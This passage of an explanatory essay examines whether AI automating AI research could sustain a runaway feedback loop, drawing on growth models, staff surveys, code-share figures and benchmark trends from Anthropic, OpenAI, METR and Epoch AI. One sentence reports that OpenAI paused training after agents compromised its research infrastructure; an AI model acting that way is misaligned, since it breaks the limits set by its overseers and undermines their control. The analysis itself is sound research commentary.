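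The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when trials had not shown a clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points would multiply research effort by about 1.5, less than the factor of two the loop needs. On this basis, the economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves.

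The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as they acknowledge. It applies to people's own work, and research also depends on computing power, so the effect on research as a whole would be smaller still. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point. These corrections make their conclusion more likely to be right.

Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average, and the gain per point was probably rising. If the first eight points had made researchers only 20% more productive and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. The threshold itself depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues used threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the full range of methods. With that figure and nothing else changed, the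 loop would need only about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. With a slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, it would need 18%. The calibration therefore helps organise the evidence, but it can't support much confidence that the loop is below the threshold.

It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. According to work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that the economists cite, past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm does nothing until a company has enough computing power to use it. Automated researchers might then quickly develop many excellent methods while the models improved only as fast as new chips arrived.

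### Where an acceleration might stop

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might become superhuman at making training runs more efficient, because a computer can check the result, while it improves slowly at running a business or caring for patients. The loop could then sustain itself without a comparable acceleration in economic growth. The economists consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, though it might spread if the AI discovered, for example, how to train models on much less data.

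Two kinds of limit within AI research itself could also make an acceleration temporary. If training involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other becomes a bottleneck of the kind that Brooks and Chollet described. Some improvements also have a natural limit, including AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's kernels. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

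Some feedback loops extend beyond software. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make still more capable models. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates the software loop from feedback through better chip designs and through more chip factories. These wider loops can keep progress accelerating even if software alone would not, but they are slower because people have to build chips and factories. The definition of a self-sustaining loop used here excludes them because it holds computing power fixed. A company's growth figures also will not show which loop caused the growth.

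### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived nearly the same threshold from the mathematics of stability. He defines a "recursive reproduction number", like the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. It compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. The effects of the improvement grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above one, and die away if it is below one. The number is close to Yudkowsky's *k*, but Burtsev defines its parts precisely enough that someone could try to measure them.

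One of these parts is the fraction of AI's potential contribution that gets through the development process. An AI's good ideas do not improve the next model if they wait for review, fail a security check or never get an experiment. This fraction can be high in a laboratory where people still approve everything, if they do it efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous one that produces work nobody can use.

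In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory could cross the threshold long before its progress looked unusual, because the effect is very small at first.

The delay before an improvement returns as a better research tool limits how fast its effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.25 and a new generation of models takes a year, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 25% a year, however much the company spends. At that rate, it would double in about three years. Halving the delay would raise the limit to 56% a year. Burtsev also expects a line of research to get harder as it nears exhaustion, which would eventually bring the reproduction number back below one unless somebody opened up a new line.

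Burtsev's most original result is that laboratories can sustain a loop together even if none could alone. For example, two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements could not sustain a loop separately. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is above the threshold. This is relevant to Engelbart's group, whose inventions mostly helped people elsewhere. It also means that measurements inside one company could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry. Burtsev's simulations illustrate what follows from assumed values, and he does not offer them as forecasts.

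### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, wrote in September 2026 that, given the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very fast progress in AI and expects AI to do research autonomously at some point. But he thinks diminishing returns will still apply then, and that a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

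Naam's figure covers only the software loop, in which AI researchers improve the algorithms that make AI better or cheaper to run. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he calls the calibration tentative and restates the evidence behind his scepticism. For example, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

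Those two numbers imply very weak returns. If experiments rose as a fixed power of the number of tokens, the power would be about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. In Cunningham's calibration, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that 16 points of progress had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times that Anthropic's staff reported. Much of the disagreement between Naam and the economists could therefore come from different estimates of how much AI now raises research productivity.

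In the follow-up, Naam also questions what other models assume about adding AI researchers. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and others, in a 2026 paper, assume that doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam cites experiments in which adding agents to a team brought smaller and smaller gains on hard problems. In the more favourable of those results, each doubling of the team brought the same gain. If that pattern holds, and each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last, even a billion agents will not keep the loop going.

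The best objection to his estimate is that it takes the loop's strength from laboratories where people still do essential work. Suppose people do a tenth of the research and AI does the rest 30 times as fast as they could. By Brooks's formula, the laboratory's output is 7.7 times what it would be without AI. Doubling the AI's speed raises this to only 8.7 times, so *a* is about 0.18. If AI also learns to do the last tenth, doubling its speed doubles the output, and *a* rises to 1. The loop becomes more than five times as strong, although earlier measurements would have shown only diminishing returns.

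Naam can answer that computing power would then become the bottleneck, so *a* would not get near 1. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether this would happen. OpenAI's figures might be evidence that it would, since researchers with unlimited AI help still need chips to run experiments. But the figures might also mean that the AI tokens went into making each experiment better, which a count of experiments would miss.

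According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam had also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, before METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025. By contrast, Patel argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly once it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it works faster and never stops.

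Patel's factor of 50 would raise research input without raising *a*. If the loop stayed below the threshold, the speed-up would fade, but possibly slowly. With the compiler-like numbers, where each doubling takes 1.37 times as long as the last, a sudden 50-fold increase in research would cut a 12-month doubling to about a week. The laboratory would then complete twelve doublings, a 4,000-fold improvement, in a little more than two years before returning to roughly its old pace, all without a self-sustaining loop. A fixed supply of chips would probably keep the real increase in research far below 50-fold, but Naam could be right about the threshold and AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

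## 2026: how much of AI research AI now does

A feedback loop that is weak while people do the last tenth of the research can become strong once AI does that tenth too, so it matters which tasks people still do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this for their own laboratories, and both drew on work by the research institute Epoch AI. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that splits about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to help much here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks.

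Developing a new model involves repeating these phases thousands of times on a small scale. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more if it were trained on the easier documents first. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves computing time, plan a fair comparison and write the code. The team then trains two small models and works out whether the difference between them is meaningful. Finally, someone decides whether to reorder the documents for the next large training run, which may cost many millions of dollars.

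### Choosing a question and designing an experiment

People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases to classify the text that its coding agents produced. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. That small fraction is only weak evidence that people do the planning. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for a project may take thousands of lines.

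Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Its staff now start more projects and have more ideas than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well more important. But the company argues that these gaps may hold back progress less than one would expect, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. The argument is plausible for routine improvements, although someone still has to choose among them.

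Claude does more of the design work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings with each other, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

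Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 to 100 hours, so the agents spent eight to ten times as long on the problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher. But a company can buy a lot of competent research time at about $22 an hour if people have already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they had here. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

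Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%.

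Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher had done badly, which favours the model. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a model's suggestion is preferred 64% of the time over weak choices and 20% of the time over strong ones, the model would beat the researcher on average only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's choices were weak. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments.

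### Writing the code

AI does a larger share of the coding than of any other step in AI research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that are never merged.

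In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not only suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic doesn't reward its staff for writing more lines, but it warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

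If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's whole output in 2024. But people who mostly direct and review are unlikely to be typing more than they used to. Anthropic says the discrepancy is likely because its method of attributing code to Claude misses some of it and because other programs generate some of the remaining lines. So Claude's real share is probably well above 80%, and the share that people type by hand is small.

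Much of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The company would hardly have paid someone for that, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

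People still set the goals and review the results. Claude also checks proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

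### Running the experiments

AI has also taken over much of the routine supervision of experiments. At Anthropic, a software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several teams set up to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

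By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked less in total than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

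Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a test of one narrow skill. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

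The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The two can differ greatly. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The comparison between models is more informative because every model got the same task. It shows very rapid progress on optimisation tasks where a computer can check the answer in minutes.

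### Reading the results and deciding what enters the next model

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The count doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from extensive help. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. This may have excluded much open-ended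 research, where it is often unclear for months whether an idea has worked.

Anthropic reports greater independence. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months before. A session counts as a success only if Claude did what the user wanted without needing corrections. However, engineers chose when to use Claude, another Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time. The tasks also differ from OpenAI's, so the results don't show that Claude is the better researcher.

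Deciding which results to trust is harder than completing a task. If the team's model scores slightly higher after reading easy documents first, the order may have helped, the gain may be chance, or the test may happen to resemble the documents the model read last. An agent can check for chance by rerunning the experiment with different random numbers, but someone must still notice that the test could be at fault. Anthropic lists judging which results to trust among the things people do better for now.

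People also decide what enters the next model. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, two useful changes may interfere with each other, and a company can afford few full-size runs to test this. OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. In July and August 2026, they paused one kind of training on the company's latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a delay that AI tools could not have removed by writing code faster.

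### A survey of staff and an index of automation

Neither company can work out how much faster research now goes by adding up the steps. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to estimate their output with Mythos Preview compared with their output without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. The median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview.

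Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people can overestimate such gains, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The code figures independently suggest that the gain was substantial. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, infers from them that each researcher's output more than doubled (Kwa 2026), though some of his colleagues disagree. All these estimates compare work done with AI to work done without it, so they measure uplift rather than acceleration.

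In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale.

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives |
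| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works alone, with little or no human involvement |

By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. "Led" is slightly misleading, since a person still asks for the work and approves it.

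Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. The ratings may still be right, but a newer model might rate the same work differently. Epoch AI's ratings on this scale came from people, and it calls them quite subjective. It also warns that a list of human tasks could miss what matters if future systems do research differently. For example, AI systems doing research may not need to write each other memos.

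The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in the work, because the index counts only tasks that have reached level 4. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement in each would have been enough to lift them all to it. Later, the index could understate progress if the remaining tasks are far below level 4, because it would barely move even as the models kept improving.

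When staff reported a fourfold gain in the March survey, Claude was probably leading only a small share of the work, judging by the index. If the gain was real, nearly all of it must have come from work that people still directed closely. This suggests that an AI can save people a lot of time long before it works on its own, and that until then the share of work it leads is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

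Most of this evidence comes from two companies that sell the tools they measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers an outside view, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What happened when outsiders judged the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

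This outcome is very different from the 97% that Claude agents reached on Anthropic's safety problem. The main difference seems to be that Anthropic's agents could test each idea against a score that people had defined in advance. An open-ended question has no such score, so the agents must decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The judges had answered the same questions, so they knew what a good answer needed, but they may have favoured their own approach. Conferences like NeurIPS also reject most of what people submit. Still, the agents could do the engineering but fell short on the judgement that turns it into research, which matches the companies' own description of the gap.

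### A loop that anyone can inspect

Karpathy published the code for his "autoresearch" experiment, so outsiders can examine every step. The agent may edit only the one file that contains a small language model's design and training method, not the code that prepares the data and calculates the score.

1. The agent thinks of a change and edits the file.
2. It trains the model for a fixed few minutes.
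3. It measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again, and continues until a person stops it.

The fixed training time makes the trials comparable, but it also affects which changes do best. A larger model might learn more from each document and still do worse because it processes fewer documents in that time. The agent is therefore looking for the best model this computer can train in a few minutes, which may not be the best one for a longer run.

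Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes and kept only 20, or about 3%. With so many trials, some useless changes will look good by luck. If just 1% of the 700 were kept for that reason, about seven of the 20 would be worthless. Karpathy got a speed-up by applying all 20 to a larger model, which shows that the set as a whole was useful, but not that each change was.

The loop also misses some improvements because it rejects any change that makes the score worse, even if a second change would have turned it into a large gain. A person might pursue such an idea for a week because it makes sense in theory. The loop also leaves the agent unchanged. To improve the agent, someone would have to apply the discoveries to training a much larger model, where each trial takes far more computation than a few minutes on one computer.

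### Drexler's middle position

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people had confused AI technology improving itself with a single AI system improving itself. AI research consists of many tasks, and a company can automate them with separate tools. One tool might search for better model designs, while another prepares data and a third tests the results. Better tools then help people build better tools for each task, so the whole field could speed up enormously even if no single system rewrote itself or had the goal of becoming more capable.

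This puts Drexler between the two sides. He agrees with Karpathy that AI systems can remain tools that people use for particular jobs, and with Good that automating research could lead to very fast progress. The growth models support him on one point, because the strength of a loop in them depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research, regardless of whether the research comes from one machine or a thousand separate tools.

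Autoresearch, in which one AI improves another, fits his description well, and so do the thousands of agents that work on separate tasks at the AI companies. But the tools he described were specialised, and companies now use the same general models for almost everything. At Anthropic, Claude writes code, reviews it, judges whether sessions succeeded and rates how much of the research it leads. Separate tools from different makers would probably make different mistakes, and one might catch another's. If a single model does all these jobs, it can miss the same mistake at every check.

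### Which steps are new

The table compares what earlier tools did at each step with the division of labour in 2026.

| Step | Earlier tools | AI in 2026 | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Found what others had written about it | Suggests ideas | Set priorities |
| Designing an experiment | Searched through options that a person had listed | Proposes and revises hypotheses | Choose the problem and define success |
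| Writing the code | Translated exact instructions and completed lines | Writes most of it from a general request | Direct and review |
| Running it | Scheduled jobs and raised alarms by fixed rules | Watches runs, finds faults and fixes them | Step in when agents go wrong |
| Reading the results | Calculated statistics and drew charts | Interprets results and picks the next test | Decide which results to trust |
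| Deciding what enters the next model | Supplied measurements | Supplies evidence and arguments | Decide |

For almost any problem that a researcher can describe in English, the AI agents of 2026 can propose a hypothesis, choose a method for a loosely stated goal, and work out from a failed run what to try next. Compilers and search engines did none of this. A few earlier programs did some of it in narrow fields. EURISKO invented rules and tested them in simulated battles, and AutoML systems ran long series of experiments on model designs.

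Agents also connect the steps. A programmer in 2015 who met an error copied it into a search engine, read the answers, changed the code, compiled it, ran the program and checked the output. Each tool returned its result to the programmer, who decided which to use next. An agent can repeat this sequence many times before anyone checks its work. But OpenAI's figures suggest that, on tasks of four to eight hours, the agent still usually fails at least once and a person has to correct it.

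## 2025–2026: what would count as evidence of acceleration

By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI published these numbers in November, in a follow-up to its September report. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Even if all of it came from better agents, OpenAI's models might not be improving any faster than before, because research could have become harder or researchers could be waiting for the same computers.

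OpenAI sorts its own measurements into research inputs, how researchers do the work, and research outputs. Acceleration concerns outputs. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how closely they measure outputs and how many other causes they rule out.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can show | What else could produce the same figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How widely people use the tools | Longer code, or code that nobody needed |
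| Self-reported uplift | How useful people find the tools | Optimism, or a shift towards jobs that suit AI |
| Controlled trials | Uplift on particular tasks | Chance, or people withholding some of their tasks |
| Capability gained per year | Whether models improve faster | More computing power or staff, a new method, or tuning to the benchmarks |
| The same, allowing for computing power and staff | Whether research has become more productive | A new method that people devised |

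Trials are stronger evidence than surveys because researchers assign AI use at random, which rules out most other explanations for the result. But a trial measures uplift only on a few hours' work with one generation of models. To learn whether uplift is rising, researchers would have to repeat the trial with each new generation, and METR found that hard once developers refused to work without AI.

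The two strongest kinds of evidence measure the outcome but don't identify its cause. A laboratory with the same staff and computers might speed up because of its AI tools or because someone had a very good idea. A convincing case for the break view therefore needs both a rise in the rate of progress that staff and computing power don't explain and a separate estimate of uplift from AI tools that is large enough to account for that rise.

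### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, Brooks's formula gives an overall speedup of 1.78. That speedup can never exceed 2, however fast the coding gets.

Kwa started from the same eightfold rise in July 2026 and concluded that each researcher's output had more than doubled. The two calculations differ because the first assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. On that assumption, the eightfold rise could not have happened, because researchers who finish at most twice as many projects would need at most twice as much code. Since Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much, they must have used at least four times as much code for each unit of other work. Kwa assumes that they divide their time sensibly,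 so the extra code must have had some value.

How much the extra code increased output depends on how well code can replace other work, such as thinking or reading results. Kwa's basic model gives code and other work equal weight and multiplies their square roots. With eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when code can't replace other work and is higher the more easily it can.

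| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No speed is enough | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is almost the same whether code is a good or poor replacement for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor replacement, people turn to other work, and they can merge eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their day. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to merge that much code.

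Kwa also considered the likely case that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. This lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and his central guess is about 2.5.

All these figures count a line of AI-written code as equal to a line from before 2025. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a factor of 1.83, a middle value in that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2. Staff may also write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

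Kwa presents his conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it and with his assumptions. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. The weakest assumption is probably that people allocate their time sensibly, because an agent can write thousands of lines of code while its user does something else, and the number of lines is then poor evidence of their value. But Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code, which is too pessimistic.

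### What staff surveys add

In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate of 2 for their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6. In the spring, the typical estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. By October, answers to informal polls on the company's chat system had reached 12, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little thought into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

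If people overestimated uplift by the same factor each time, the factor cancels out, and uplift did double between February and the spring even though every answer was too high. But the polls reached different people, and few of them can remember well what a week without AI was like. The spring survey also offered fixed answer choices and gave an uplift of 1.25 as an example, which could have influenced the replies.

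In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing an earlier survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. A survey on whether a model could replace a researcher would not detect a model that makes every researcher twice as fast. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that came out after the model's release and did not think Anthropic's report had established this.

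For its November report, OpenAI asked research staff a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person's uplift is about 1.67. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by exaggerating. Still, this question about trade-offs produced a far lower figure than Anthropic's 4.

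### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Researchers also need computing power, so an uplift of 2 doesn't double the speed of research. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that gives the labour speed-up an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The similarity to the earlier 1.78 is a coincidence, since that figure was one person's output. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

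Anthropic's estimate in April was much lower. It judged that a fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling progress through uplift alone would need roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported. If progress scales as a fixed power of labour, the second figure implies an exponent of about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then make progress 1.3 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. How much speedup a survey answer implies therefore depends on how much computing power limits research, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with data from four companies.

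Greenblatt himself did not accept the fourfold figure. He estimated that labour productivity had actually risen by a factor of about 1.6, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Todd estimated that this would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which was only starting to be noticeable.

### Public measures of capability

The alternative is to look for acceleration in the models' results. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, analysed four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each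 curve predicted the next six months' results, then added one more result and repeated the test. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best predictor of scores was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which AI companies began to release in 2024, write out long intermediate working before they answer. Their scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

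Two straight lines mean the rate rose once and then stayed constant, as the continuum view would predict. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted the data almost as well, so they do not rule out a rate that is still rising.

The timing of the change is more informative than its shape. It came in 2024, before there was good evidence that AI tools made expert programmers faster, and in METR's trial the tools of early 2025 slowed some of them down. So AI assistance probably explains little of the change. People had devised a new way of training models, and companies were also using more computing power on each answer. A new method can speed up progress for years without help from AI in research.

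WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that companies had not made a focus of training. The other measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have deliberately sought improvement. The speed-up may therefore be real but apply mainly to what the companies were training for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of finding a break in the trend.

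The trend in benchmark scores can also steepen for a purely statistical reason, which Todd illustrates with revenue. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, though OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The industry's best benchmark score could likewise start to rise faster when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

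Later figures show only a small change in the overall rate. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the index, iXBT reported, while Epoch's index shows the whole field gaining 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two indices use different models and periods, so the difference could easily come from how each was built.

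### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, the new model represented about six months of progress at the old rate. Many people took this as the start of a feedback loop.

The size of the jump depended on where the analyst put the break. With a break at Opus 4.5, the trend rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a break one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart, so a small shift in either release date would have changed it a great deal.

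Mythos Preview was far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but outsiders who converted the scores to Epoch's scale found it roughly on the trend of the best models from all companies. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. The outsiders made a different comparison but worked mostly from Anthropic's own data, so their result is not a separate measurement.

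Todd considered three other explanations. Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, its models might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made its researchers much faster. He thought the most plausible explanations were extra computing power and either catching up or a fluke.

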